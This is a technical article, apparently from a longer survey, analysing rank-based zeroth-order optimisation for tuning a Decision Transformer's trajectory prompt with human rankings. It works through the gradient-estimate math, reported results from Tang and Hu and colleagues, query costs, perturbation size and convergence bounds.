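$$\nabla f \cdot \hat g = |\nabla f \cdot (\xi_1 - \xi_2)| \ge 0$$

On a straight slope, a correct comparison never sends the prompt uphill. The difference $\xi_1 - \xi_2$ has one part along the gradient and another at right angles to it. The comparison fixes the sign of the first part, so this part adds up from one comparison to the next, with an average size of $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13$. The second part has no effect on which candidate wins. It's as likely to point one way as the other, and it averages to zero. What remains is

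$$\mathbb E[\hat g] = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,\frac{\nabla f}{\|\nabla f\|}$$

which points exactly uphill, and the program steps the other way. A full ranking uses every pair once, so its average is the same, but with less random scatter around it.

Real slopes bend, and a bend can put two candidates in an order that the slope alone wouldn't. Tang and colleagues prove that

$$\nabla f \cdot \mathbb E[\hat g] \;\ge\; \|\nabla f\| - C_d\,\mu L$$

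where $L$ is a limit on the curvature of $f$ and $C_d$ is a constant that depends only on the dimension. The subtracted term allows for the pairs that curvature has reversed. A smaller $\mu$ shrinks it, although candidates that are too close together look the same to a person. Where the slope is flatter than $C_d\,\mu L$, the inequality guarantees nothing.

The proof assumes that $f$ is smooth and that the ranker makes no mistakes. It shows convergence only to a stationary point, where the slope is zero, and this may not be the best prompt. For the cheetah, $f$ isn't strictly smooth, because the cheetah's feet strike the ground and its network uses ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero. This is probably harmless in practice.

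A weighted average of all the candidates gives a better direction than the simpler method of keeping only the winner. Much of the winner's random variation had nothing to do with why it won, and in many dimensions this noise dominates. On a straight slope in 135 dimensions, the best of fifteen candidates lies on average about 81 degrees from the downhill direction, where 90 degrees would mean no progress. The weighted average of all fifteen lies at about 73 degrees, so a step of the same length gets about twice as far downhill.

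Tang and colleagues saw the same advantage in tests on two standard functions of 100 variables, with fifteen evaluations per round. Their method beat GLD-Fast, which uses only the winner, and CMA-ES, a popular heuristic that also works from rankings. It did about as well as a method that received the actual values of $f$.

### How long a step to take

The average of $\hat g$ has the same length on a gentle slope as on a steep one, because a ranking doesn't record how much better the winner was. In ordinary gradient descent, the steps shrink as the slope flattens near the optimum. With rankings, the random part of each step doesn't shrink, so a fixed $\eta$ leaves the prompt jittering around a good value.

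For their simulated robots, Tang and colleagues reduced $\eta$ and $\mu$ as the search went on. They also propose a line search, which needs a second query in each round. Once the program has a direction, it shows the person the result of the current prompt next to the results of several steps of different lengths in that direction, and asks only which is best. If the person picks the current prompt, the program keeps it. If the person judges consistently, the prompt never gets worse from one round to the next. The person can also see whether the search is still making progress.

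They used a version of this method when they ranked pictures from an image generator themselves. The adjustable input had 576 numbers, more than four times as many as the cheetah's prompt. The program showed six images at a time, and the whole search took 10 to 20 rounds of feedback. Two additions made better use of these rounds. First, the line search also included the best candidate seen while estimating the direction, so a good candidate found by chance wasn't lost. Second, if the current image still ranked best, the program drew new noise around it and averaged the new direction with the earlier ones from the same point.

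The starting images were already the best of several random ones. Some of the resulting images had visibly better hands and eyes, and one gained the orange juice specified in the text. This shows that so few rankings can be useful when small changes are enough.

### Applying the rule to a trajectory prompt

Hu and colleagues start from the demonstration, written out as a single list:

$$x_0 = \hat R^\ast_1 \,\|\, s^\ast_1 \,\|\, a^\ast_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, \hat R^\ast_{K^\ast} \,\|\, s^\ast_{K^\ast} \,\|\, a^\ast_{K^\ast}$$

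where $\|$ means "followed by". From there the algorithm is the five steps above, with a fixed step size and no line search. One of their formulas seems to add each perturbation to the previous candidate, but in their algorithm all the candidates scatter around the current prompt, as in Tang and colleagues' original.

Every entry receives noise of the same size, which makes sense only if the entries have similar scales. Noise of 0.1 noticeably changes a torque between −1 and 1 but barely changes a return-to-go of −40. Hu and colleagues don't describe any rescaling for this method, but in their later method, Prompt Diffuser, Hu, Zhao and colleagues rescale every kind of entry to lie between −1 and 1.

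Noise also doesn't work in discrete spaces, as Rietz, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Pre-Trained Decision Transformers with Prompt-Tuning Bandits*. One of their test agents has an action that is either "stop" or "don't stop", and adding a little noise to it gives a value that is neither. The cheetah doesn't have this problem because its states and torques are all continuous.

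The simulated ranker sorts the candidates by one of two functions. The offline one is the prediction error on stored data $\mathcal P$, and the online one is the total reward with a minus sign, so that lower is better in both:

$$f_{\text{offline}}(x) = \mathbb E_{\tau \sim \mathcal P}\left[\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(a_t - \pi(x, \tau_t)\big)^2\right], \qquad f_{\text{online}}(x) = -\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$$

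Here $a_t$ is the recorded action and $\pi(x, \tau_t)$ is the action the frozen agent predicts given the prompt $x$ and the recorded history $\tau_t$.

No human ranked anything in these experiments, and both functions already use the speed that the person in the cheetah example is trying to convey. The stored recordings show a cheetah running at the right speed, and the simulator's reward includes the target speed $v^\ast$.

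The offline version doesn't technically need a ranking, because the program knows the error exactly and has access to the network, so it could compute the true gradient. Hu, Zhao and colleagues tried this with a soft prompt of the same size, and it did slightly worse than the ranking method on both cheetah tasks. On the ant task it did much worse, with a return of 379.1 against 427.9, and the untuned demonstration scored 420.2. It would be surprising if exact gradients were less useful than gradients estimated from a ranking, so the gradient version may have overfitted the stored data or used a poor learning rate. The comparison suggests that ranking loses little, but it doesn't show that ranking is the better way to use stored data.

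### What the tuning gained

Hu and colleagues tested the method on four sets of tasks, with three random seeds each. Cheetah-vel is the speed task, and Ant-dir is the ant task with 50 directions. In Cheetah-dir, the cheetah has to run fast either forwards or backwards. In reach-v2, from the Meta-World benchmark, a robot arm moves its hand to a given point. The table compares prompting with an expert demonstration, tuning that kind of prompt with the offline ranking, and fine-tuning all the weights.

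| Task | Expert prompt | After ranking | Full fine-tuning | Gain from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-dir | 934.6 ± 4.4 | 941.5 ± 3.2 | 936.9 ± 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Cheetah-vel | −43.5 ± 3.4 | −39.5 ± 3.7 | −40.1 ± 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Ant-dir | 420.2 ± 5.1 | 427.9 ± 4.3 | 425.2 ± 8.6 | 7.7 |
| reach-v2 | 469.8 ± 29.9 | 472.5 ± 29.0 | 478.1 ± 27.8 | 2.7 |
| Average | 445.3 | 450.3 | 450.0 | 5.0 |

The online version came out almost the same, with an average of 449.9. Hu and colleagues conclude that tuning about 0.03% as many numbers can match or beat full fine-tuning. The averages can't decide between the two methods. They differ by 0.3, while the scores on reach-v2 alone vary by almost 30. (The four entries in the ranking column in fact average 450.6, not 450.3, which changes nothing.)

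The gains on Cheetah-dir and Ant-dir exceed the spread of either score in the comparison. On Cheetah-vel the gain of 4.0 is barely larger than the spreads of 3.4 and 3.7, and on reach-v2 it's less than a tenth of them. Even the two clearer gains are weak evidence with so few seeds. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the Cheetah-dir gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.4^2 + 3.2^2}{3}} \approx 3.1$$

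The gain is about 2.2 times this, but the usual 5% test with three seeds on each side requires about 2.8 times. For Ant-dir, the ratio is 2.0. A seed-by-seed comparison might be more conclusive, because the tuned and untuned scores probably come from the same three agents, but Hu and colleagues report only averages. All four gains are in the same direction, so a small real improvement seems more likely than none.

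The gain from rankings is small partly because the initial prompts were already good. A version of the agent without prompts scored −46.2, −146.6, 110.5 and 264.1 on the four tasks. Measured from those scores, the expert demonstration accounts for at least 96% of the improvement on every task, and the rankings account for the rest. Cheetah-dir also doesn't test adaptation to a new task, because training and testing use the same two directions. The results show that rankings can refine a prompt that already works. The person in the example has no such prompt, and her search starts from the wrong speed.

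The meaning of "full fine-tuning" in the table is also in some doubt. In 2023, Hu and colleagues described these results as tuning on the full replay buffer, which holds all the data from the target tasks. In 2024, Hu, Zhao and colleagues reported the same scores as results with only a few samples. They added a separate result for fine-tuning on all the data, with 100 passes through it instead of 20, which averaged 496.6. If the later description is right, the ranking method gained 5 of the 51 points that fine-tuning could have added to the expert prompt's score.

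Hu and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot data. They trained the agents on medium-quality runs, gave them prompts from expert runs, and scaled the scores so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level.

| Robot | Expert prompt | After ranking | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42.5 ± 0.0 | 42.7 ± 0.1 | 42.7 ± 0.1 |
| Hopper | 68.9 ± 1.6 | 70.4 ± 2.0 | 71.1 ± 1.7 |
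| Walker | 74.6 ± 2.7 | 76.3 ± 1.7 | 75.7 ± 1.5 |
| Average | 62.0 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

The gains on Hopper and Walker are within the spread. The gain on HalfCheetah exceeds it, but 0.2 points out of 100 is too small to matter in practice. An agent that learned from mediocre runs stayed mediocre when given an expert prompt, as the Bayesian account would predict. Neither tuning the prompt nor fine-tuning the agent changed that, though fine-tuning had fewer than 256 expert samples to learn from.

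The evidence for the method is strongest when data is scarce. Hu and colleagues varied the number of stored samples from the target task and found that prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning on all four sets of tasks with 32 to 256 samples, though the gap shrank as the samples increased. One reason is that fine-tuning can make the agent worse. On the speed task, the fine-tuned agent's return fell below −120 early on, far worse than the untuned agent's, and never fully caught up with prompt tuning. Prompt tuning has fewer ways to go wrong because it adjusts only 135 numbers, and it starts close to a demonstration that works.

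Every task had a range in which adding samples made the results worse, which Hu and colleagues attribute to bad samples in the small data sets. These samples are recordings that the offline function uses to score candidates, and the program can rank candidates on the same recordings any number of times. Good results with 32 samples are therefore not evidence that the method would work well with only 32 rankings.

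### How many rankings it took

Hu and colleagues say that the method needs only a small number of oracle calls, but they don't give the number. Each query is a full ranking of fifteen candidates. Their algorithm makes one query per iteration, and their settings allow a maximum of 20 fine-tuning iterations, which would mean at most 20 rankings. The settings also list 8 fine-tuning steps per iteration for the offline version and 10 for the online one. If each step updates the prompt once, there are up to $20 \times 8 = 160$ updates offline and $20 \times 10 = 200$ online.

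| Reading | Rankings | Candidates to evaluate | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking per iteration | 20 | 300 | 2,100 |
| One per step, offline | 160 | 2,400 | 16,800 |
| One per step, online | 200 | 3,000 | 21,000 |

The larger numbers seem somewhat more likely, because the settings for training the original agent use the same wording (10 steps per iteration for up to 5,000 iterations), and a step there would normally be one weight update. But the printed algorithm supports the smaller number, and the paper doesn't link to any code that could settle the question.

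The list has no value for the perturbation size $\mu$, and possibly none for the step size $\eta$. It does include a learning rate of 0.0001. With fifteen fully ranked candidates in 135 dimensions, $\tilde g$ has a typical length of about 4, so if 0.0001 were the step size, even 200 steps in exactly the same direction would move the prompt by only

$$200 \times 4 \times 0.0001 = 0.08$$

spread over all 135 numbers. That hardly fits the large differences in certain entries that Hu and colleagues saw after tuning. The learning rate probably belongs to the training of the network's weights, where the same value appears. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment would have to find $\mu$ and $\eta$ by trial, and every trial uses up rankings as well.

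In the online version, every candidate needs at least one run of the agent, so a prompt for a single target speed takes at least 300 runs on the first reading and 3,000 on the second. A simulator can easily do either. At ten seconds per run, a person would need 50 minutes to watch the first set and more than eight hours to watch the second, plus the time to rank them.

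## Choosing how many candidates to rank and how different to make them

Ranking fifteen candidates at a time works for a program, which can sort them instantly, but a person has to watch every clip. It therefore matters whether fewer candidates would be enough, whether the person has to rank all of them, and how different they should look.

### Ten in order or the best of a hundred

Tang and colleagues got better results from ranking 10 candidates in full than from picking the best of 100, even though the full ranking gives the order of only 45 pairs and the single pick gives 99. They tested both methods on two functions of 100 variables, a round bowl and the Rosenbrock function, which is a standard test for optimisers because of its narrow, curved valley.

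The 99 pairs are worth less than they seem because the winner is in every one of them. When the program averages the differences, the losers' noise nearly cancels out, but the winner's noise stays in full. Tang and colleagues capture this in a bound on the average squared length of the estimated direction:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde g\|^2 \;\le\; M_1 + q\,M_2 + \frac{2d}{|\mathcal E|}, \qquad q = \frac{N}{|\mathcal E|^2}, \qquad N = k\,(m^2 + mk - k^2 + k - 4m + 2)$$

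$|\mathcal E|$ is again the number of candidate pairs whose order the ranking determines, and $N$ is the number of ordered pairs of these comparisons that share a candidate. $M_2$ measures how strongly two such comparisons push the estimate in the same direction, and is at most $2d$. $M_1$ bounds the squared length of the average direction. That average is the useful part of the estimate, so only the other two terms are scatter.

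The value of $q$ is $9{,}702/99^2 \approx 0.99$ for the best of 100 and $720/45^2 \approx 0.36$ for ten ranked in order. If $m$ grows while $k$ stays fixed, $q$ tends to $1/k$, so extra candidates soon stop reducing the scatter unless the person also ranks more of them. With $M_2$ at its maximum, the scatter terms sum to $2d$ for the best of 100, which is no better than a single comparison, and to $0.76d$ for ten ranked in order.

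This exaggerates the difference, because the bound doesn't account for how much further downhill the best of 100 usually lies than the better of two. We can calculate the quality of each direction on a perfectly straight slope, and the table shows the results for the cheetah's 135 numbers. The last column is the fraction of a step's length that goes downhill, where 1 would be directly downhill.

| What the person does | Runs | Pairs settled | Comparisons that always suffice | Downhill fraction |
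|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Orders 5 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Picks the best of 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 0.15 |
| Orders the top 3 of 15 | 15 | 39 | 20 | 0.22 |
| Orders 10 | 10 | 45 | 22 | 0.23 |
| Orders 15 | 15 | 105 | 42 | 0.29 |
| Picks the best of 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 0.21 |

Picking the best of $m$ candidates takes $m-1$ comparisons, since every other candidate has to lose once. A complete order takes more. Fifteen clips have $15!$ possible orders, about 1.3 trillion, and a comparison can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain, so the worst case needs at least 41 comparisons. *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements* (Peczarski, 2011) gives the exact number as 42. For up to 11 items, the lower bound calculated this way is exact (Stober and Weiß, 2022, *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*), so ten clips take 22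 comparisons and five take 7. Ordering ten clips therefore takes a tenth of the runs and less than a quarter of the comparisons needed to pick the best of 100, and it produces a slightly better direction.

The person could also compare 42 separate pairs with no candidates in common. The errors would then average out faster and the downhill fraction would rise to 0.41, but she would have to watch 84 runs instead of 15. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (Saha, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result for convex (bowl-shaped) functions. Asking about $m$ separate pairs at once can cut the number of rounds by a factor of about $m$, whereas naming the winner of $m$ candidates cuts it only by a factor of about $\log m$. No method can improve on either rate.

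Tang and colleagues found the same pattern on three simulated robots, where they adjusted the 18 to 108 weights of a simple controller instead of a prompt. Their method used full rankings of five runs. Each ranking gives ten pairwise comparisons, but these are not independent because they share runs. The method did better than SCOBO, an earlier comparison method, when SCOBO had four independent comparisons per round, and worse when SCOBO had ten. It also clearly beat CMA-ES on all three robots when both methods received the same kind of ranking.

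### What a ranking costs the person

In *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), five people compared videos of a four-legged robot and took about 7 seconds per answer. At that pace, 42 comparisons take about five minutes, whether the person is sorting fifteen clips or judging separate pairs. A complete ranking saves time only if the person can do it faster than one pair at a time. That might be possible with all fifteen clips on the screen, but it would be worth timing.

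Two complete orderings of fifteen clips could take 84 comparisons, and *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) puts the number of answers a person can tolerate giving at around a hundred.

A rough order is nearly as good as a complete one. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm* (Ye, 2025) presents a method that uses only the best and worst quarters of the candidates, weights the candidates within each quarter equally, and ignores the middle half. With sixteen clips, the person would pick the four best and the four worst. On the straight slope, this gives a downhill fraction of 0.28, compared with 0.30 for a complete order. Ye also proves that the number of evaluations grows no faster than for methods that receive actual values. The proof allows for randomness in the task but assumes that the ranker makes no mistakes.

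*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) makes a similar compromise for images. Users select several of the images shown, because comparing them two at a time would take too much feedback when there are many numbers to adjust.

Modest evidence suggests that people are more consistent when they compare items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both ways. Their individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores.

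### How different the candidates should look

Tang and colleagues advise making the perturbation size $\mu$ as small as possible while people can still tell the results apart. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice, shows what happens if $\mu$ is too small. It gives every run $i$ a quality $u_i$, and the chance that a person prefers run $i$ to run $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

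Suppose that quality falls by 10 for every metre per second by which the cheetah misses its target. The person then prefers the better of two runs 73% of the time when they differ by 0.1 metres per second. Close to the current prompt, the difference between runs is proportional to $\mu$, so a tenfold increase in $\mu$ might look like this:

| Perturbation size | Difference in speed | Wrong answers | Downhill signal that remains |
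|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 m/s | 45% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 m/s | 12% | 76% |

A wrong answer adds the difference with its sign flipped, so an error rate of $e$ leaves only $1 - 2e$ of the downhill signal, while the scatter stays the same. The person would have to answer about $(0.76/0.10)^2 \approx 58$ times as many comparisons to get an equally good direction with the smaller perturbations.

Real people behave roughly like this model. Kadokawa and colleagues showed each participant 105 pairs of videos and a reference video of the target posture, and allowed "can't decide" as an answer. When the two robots were about equally far from the target, participants couldn't decide on around 60% of those pairs. They could always decide when the difference was large, for example when one robot had the right posture and the other stood 16 centimetres too high and tilted by 4 degrees. When they did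 choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the closest pairs.

Choosing the right pairs to show people can reduce labelling errors considerably. In *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people labelled pairs of clips of a simulated walking robot. Their labels matched the true reward 67% of the time on pairs picked because several reward models disagreed about them, and 87% of the time on pairs picked to be easier to tell apart. But in a test with a simulated labeller, picking only the clearest pairs lowered success at turning a dial from 78% to 61%, probably because the pairs became too alike.

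People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of written answers after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The rate was 59% where the first preference had been slight and 74% where it had been strong. If both sessions are equally noisy, 68% agreement means each choice matches the person's settled preference about 80% of the time. A study of ten people judging text is weak evidence about how people judge robot clips, but the pattern fits the other two studies.

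Tang and colleagues simulated a fallible ranker by adding random noise to the function values before sorting them. Their method, using only the rankings, performed about as well as one given the noisy values, and better on the Rosenbrock function. This noise mostly swaps candidates with similar values, which is realistic. The simulation doesn't cover a ranker who tires, changes her mind about what she wants, or consistently mistakes a bouncy gait for a fast one.

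### When the candidates are too far apart

Increasing $\mu$ makes the candidates easier for the person to rank, but it also weakens the assumption that $f$ is linear. Suppose $f$ is a round bowl, equal to the squared distance to the ideal prompt, and the current prompt is a distance $D$ from the ideal. The change in $f$ for each candidate is the sum of a slope term and a curvature term. Across candidates, the slope term varies by about $2\mu D$ and the curvature term by about $\mu^2\sqrt{2d}$. For a prompt of $d = 135$ numbers, these variations are equal at $\mu \approx 0.12D$. A typical candidate is then 1.4 times as far from the current prompt as the ideal prompt is, and the ranking depends as much on each candidate's distance from the current prompt as on its direction.

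Reducing $\mu$ makes misjudgment worse, while increasing it adds more error from curvature. In this simple model, the direction is most accurate when the two disturb the ranking equally, so the smallest visible difference is a sensible first guess for $\mu$ but may not be the best value. If most clips in the first query look the same, the person could double $\mu$ and try again, although this uses up a query.

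Saha and colleagues' method avoids much of the problem by comparing two candidates the same distance from the current point, on opposite sides. On a round bowl, curvature raises $f$ equally for both, so it can't affect which one ranks higher. Mirrored pairs should therefore allow a larger $\mu$, and they would be easy to add to a ranking of the cheetah's runs.

Noise also makes the physical states in a trajectory prompt inconsistent with one another, sometimes by a large amount. Suppose we add independent noise of 0.1 radians to each joint angle in the cheetah's prompt. Successive states are 0.05 seconds apart, so the change in angle between them is typically off by 0.14 radians, which implies a velocity error of almost 3 radians per second. But the noise changes the recorded joint velocity by only about 0.1 radians per second. The agent never encountered such a contradiction in training,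 so it may stumble instead of running slightly faster or slower. The person's rankings would then reflect how well the agent copes with damaged prompts, which has little to do with speed.

Shifting all five time steps by the same amount would avoid most of this, since the change from one step to the next would stay as recorded. It would also reduce the search from 135 numbers to 27. But the program could no longer adjust the steps separately, which some good prompts might require.

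### Paying for the step size

A ranking indicates which way to move the prompt but not how far. On the round bowl, the best step along a direction with a downhill fraction of 0.29 is 29% as long as the distance to the ideal prompt. Any step longer than 58% of that distance leaves the prompt worse than before. The person doesn't know the distance, so a fixed $\eta$ could make the prompt worse.

The line search replaces this gamble with a second query, in which the person picks the best from

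$$\{\,x,\;\; x - \eta\gamma\,\tilde g,\;\; x - \eta\gamma^2\,\tilde g,\;\; \dots,\;\; x - \eta\gamma^{\,l-1}\,\tilde g\,\}$$

where $x$ is the current prompt, $l$ is the number of options and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which each step is shorter than the last. A budget of ten queries then pays for five directions instead of ten. The extra query is an easy one, however. Picking the best of five takes 4 comparisons, against 42 for ordering fifteen clips, so if her time is the real limit, a line search adds less than a tenth to each round.

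Tang and colleagues used more evaluations for the line search in their main tests, five of the fifteen in each round. The method still worked when they raised the number of variables from 100 to 10,000. When comparing values of $m$ and $k$, they used $\gamma = 0.1$, which makes the shortest of five options a ten-thousandth of $\eta$. A program can still rank such a small step against the current prompt, but the two clips would look identical to a person. For human rankers, they chose $\gamma = 0.5$.

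The line search also assumes that the person can recognise a real improvement. If she picks at random between clips that look alike, the prompt may drift while she believes it is improving. An easy way to check for this would be to show her the current prompt's clip twice without telling her. If she strongly prefers one copy to the other, there is little reason to trust her other choices in that query.

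### The trial with human rankings

Tang and colleagues used human rankings only in their image trial, where they adjusted the random numbers that the image generator Stable Diffusion starts from. They set $\mu = 0.1$ after checking that they could still see differences between the images. The user alternated between ranking as many of the best images as they liked and picking a single best one. Each final picture required viewing roughly 60 to 120 images over 10 to 20 rounds, and only half of those rounds produced a search direction.

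The researchers ranked the images themselves and decided from experience when to stop, whereas the runs guided by the automatic CLIP score always lasted 50 rounds. They don't report a blind comparison or how often the search failed to improve a picture. The trial also has no control in which someone picks the best of 100 random images.

*Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026), which adjusts the same kind of starting noise with an automatic preference score, suggests that this control matters. Untuned images scored 9.80, the best of many random images scored 13.69, and images optimised using the same number of generated images scored 14.19. Picking the best random image therefore achieved almost 90% of the gain. Tang and colleagues did start from the best of several random images, but used far fewer than 100.

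The size of the search space is also unclear. Tang and colleagues give the starting noise as $64 \times 3 \times 3 = 576$ numbers, but Stable Diffusion normally uses $64 \times 64 \times 4 = 16{,}384$ for a 512 by 512 pixel image. If 576 is a mistake, a complete ranking of six images has a downhill fraction of about 0.02 instead of 0.08, and much of the improvement probably came from keeping the best image found so far.

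A more convincing test would resemble *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), which collected 7,650 comparisons from people who didn't know how each image had been made. They clearly preferred the optimised images to the originals, and liked those optimised for their own taste most. The optimiser relied on a model trained on people's earlier preferences, so the result supports tuning towards an individual but doesn't show that 10 or 20 direct rankings are enough.

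## How far a given number of ranking queries can move a prompt

Suppose the person will answer 20 queries, and in each she can either compare two runs or rank fifteen. The search starts from a recording of a run at 1.2 metres per second, and she wants a run at 2. The prompt has $d = 135$ adjustable numbers. Assume at first that she makes no mistakes and that the candidates are close enough together for the shortfall $f$ to be almost linear across them.

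### The longest possible path

The prompt can't end up further from its starting point than the total length of its steps:

$$\|x_{20} - x_0\| \;\le\; \eta \sum_{t=1}^{20} \|\tilde g_t\|$$

With a full ranking of fifteen, the estimated direction $\tilde g$ has a typical length of 3.9, so twenty rankings can move the prompt by at most about $77\eta$.

We can roughly estimate how far the prompt needs to move by comparing two recordings. In the simulator's units, a recording at 2 metres per second differs from one at 1.2 by 0.8 in each of the five forward-velocity entries, which alone gives a distance of $0.8\sqrt5 \approx 1.8$. The estimate is rough because real recordings would also differ in their joint angles and torques, while a freely adjusted prompt might get the same result with a smaller change.

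With the learning rate of 0.0001 in Hu and colleagues' settings, which is an unlikely step size, twenty rankings could move the prompt by at most 0.008, less than half a percent of that distance.

Under the theory of Tang and colleagues, the suggested learning rate for $T$ queries is $\eta = 1/\sqrt{dT}$ when the constants that describe the function are all 1. For 20 queries this is 0.019, about 190 times the listed learning rate. The prompt could then move a distance of at most 1.5, which would nearly be enough if it moved straight towards the target.

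### How much of the movement is useful

Each candidate's noise has one part along the gradient and 134 parts at right angles to it. The useful part of a single comparison averages $2/\sqrt\pi \approx 1.13$, as before. The difference between two noise vectors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$ in every direction, so its typical length is $\sqrt{2d} = \sqrt{270} \approx 16.4$. The fraction that goes downhill is therefore

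$$\frac{1.13}{16.4} \approx 0.07$$

In a full ranking of $m$ candidates, the one in place $p$ has the weight $2p - m - 1$, divided by the number of pairs. The sideways parts of the noise have nothing to do with the order, so their variances simply add up. In each sideways direction the variance is

$$\frac{\sum_p (2p-m-1)^2}{\big(m(m-1)/2\big)^2} = \frac{4(m+1)}{3m(m-1)}$$

This is 2 for a pair and 0.102 for fifteen candidates. Over 134 directions, the sideways length for fifteen candidates is $\sqrt{134 \times 0.102} \approx 3.7$. The downhill part is still 1.13, which gives a fraction of $1.13/\sqrt{1.13^2 + 3.7^2} \approx 0.29$.

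The downhill parts of the steps all point the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps. The sideways parts point in random directions and partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

| After 20 queries on a straight slope | Comparing 2 runs | Ordering 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to watch | 40 | 300 |
| Total length of the steps | $329\eta$ | $77\eta$ |
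| Movement downhill | $22.6\eta$ | $22.6\eta$ |
| Movement sideways | $73\eta$ | $16.5\eta$ |
| Downhill fraction of the net movement | 0.29 | 0.81 |

Twenty comparisons therefore produce about as good a direction as one ranking of fifteen.

The program needs $\eta \approx 0.08$ to move the prompt 1.8 downhill in twenty steps. At that value, full rankings also move the prompt 1.3 sideways, or about 0.11 for each number in it. Single comparisons move it 5.8 sideways, or 0.5 for each number, which is almost 30 degrees for a joint angle in radians.

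Random errors of 30 degrees in every joint angle will probably affect how the cheetah runs, though whether they do any harm depends on the agent. If none of the 134 sideways directions affected the agent's behavior, the size of the prompt wouldn't matter, and twenty comparisons would do as well as twenty rankings.

On the round bowl, sideways movement matters a great deal because every direction counts equally. If the ideal prompt is a distance $D$ away, one step changes the squared distance on average to

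$$D_{\text{new}}^2 = D^2 - 2(1.13)\,\eta D + \eta^2 V$$

where $V$ is the mean squared length of $\tilde g$, 14.9 for a full ranking and 270 for a comparison. The middle term is the gain from moving downhill and the last term is the cost of the step's length. The best step size is $\eta = 1.13D/V$. If the program somehow knew $D$ in every round, twenty full rankings would leave 41% of the original distance and twenty comparisons would leave 95%. If the gap in speed shrank in proportion, the cheetah would end up at 1.67 metres per second with the rankings and at 1.24 with the comparisons. Getting within 10% of the original distance would take 52 rankings or 974 comparisons.

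In practice $D$ is unknown. If the program starts with the best step size and never reduces it, the distance each step adds eventually cancels the distance it removes, and the prompt can't on average get closer than half the original distance. After twenty rankings, 53% of the original distance is left.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Tang and colleagues prove a bound on the smallest slope that the search meets in $T$ rounds:

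$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{t}\|\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|\Big] \;\le\; \frac{f(x_0)-f^\ast}{\eta T} + C_d\,\mu L + \frac{\eta L}{2}\,V$$

Here $f^\ast$ is a lower bound on the shortfall, $L$ bounds the curvature, and $V$ can be any upper bound on the mean squared length of $\tilde g$. The first term is large if the steps are too short or too few, and the last is large if they are too long. With the step length that best balances these two terms, the bound shrinks like $\sqrt{d/T}$.

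For the round bowl with a very small perturbation size, the best step size makes this bound $\sqrt{V/T}$ times the starting slope. Twenty full rankings guarantee that the search will reach a point where the slope is at most 86% of the starting slope. With twenty comparisons, the bound is 370% of the starting slope, which guarantees nothing. The bound drops below the starting slope only after more than 270 comparisons.

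A small slope doesn't guarantee a good prompt, and the bound applies only to the flattest point along the way. The program can't identify that point because rankings don't measure steepness.

On a strongly convex function, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, a point with zero slope is always the best point. For such functions without randomness, Ye proves that the number of queries grows in proportion to $d$, up to logarithmic factors, and only logarithmically with the accuracy. When the task is random, Ye's method needs more queries, in proportion to $d/\varepsilon$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value on a strongly convex function, and to $d/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a slope of $\varepsilon$ on other smooth functions. All candidates in one ranking have to face the same random conditions, such as the same starting position.

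Even so, these rates can't hold for every kind of randomness if the program receives only rankings. Suppose that raising one number in the prompt improves the run by 1 point from six starting positions in ten and worsens it by 2 points from the other four. The change is harmful on average, since $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$. But six rankings in ten favour it, and the rankings don't show that the losses are larger than the gains. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) reports that in problems with a random objective, noisy comparisons may not identify even the direction of the gradient. Ye's rates must therefore rely on a condition that rules out such cases, or on step sizes that depend on more than the rankings.

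#### When the ranker makes mistakes

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, found limits that apply to every method. They assume a strongly convex function and a ranker who compares two points and answers correctly with a probability of at least

$$\tfrac12 + \min\{\delta_0,\; c\,|f(y)-f(x)|^{\kappa-1}\}$$

where $\delta_0$ and $c$ are positive constants. With $\kappa = 1$, the ranker is equally reliable on easy and hard pairs. With $\kappa = 2$, reliability drops towards a coin toss as the two candidates become more alike, which is what normally distributed errors of judgment produce. For a large enough number of comparisons $T$, the average shortfall that remains in the worst case is at least of order

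$$e^{-c' T/d} \ \text{ if } \kappa = 1, \qquad \sqrt{d/T} \ \text{ if } \kappa = 2$$

with another constant $c'$. For a ranker of the more human kind, halving the remaining shortfall eventually takes four times as many comparisons.

Tang and colleagues' guarantee also contains $\sqrt{d/T}$, but as a limit on the slope rather than the shortfall. On a strongly convex function, the shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the slope, so their guarantee corresponds to a shortfall of roughly $d/T$. This is below the minimum that Jamieson and colleagues prove, but the two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues assume a ranker who makes no mistakes.

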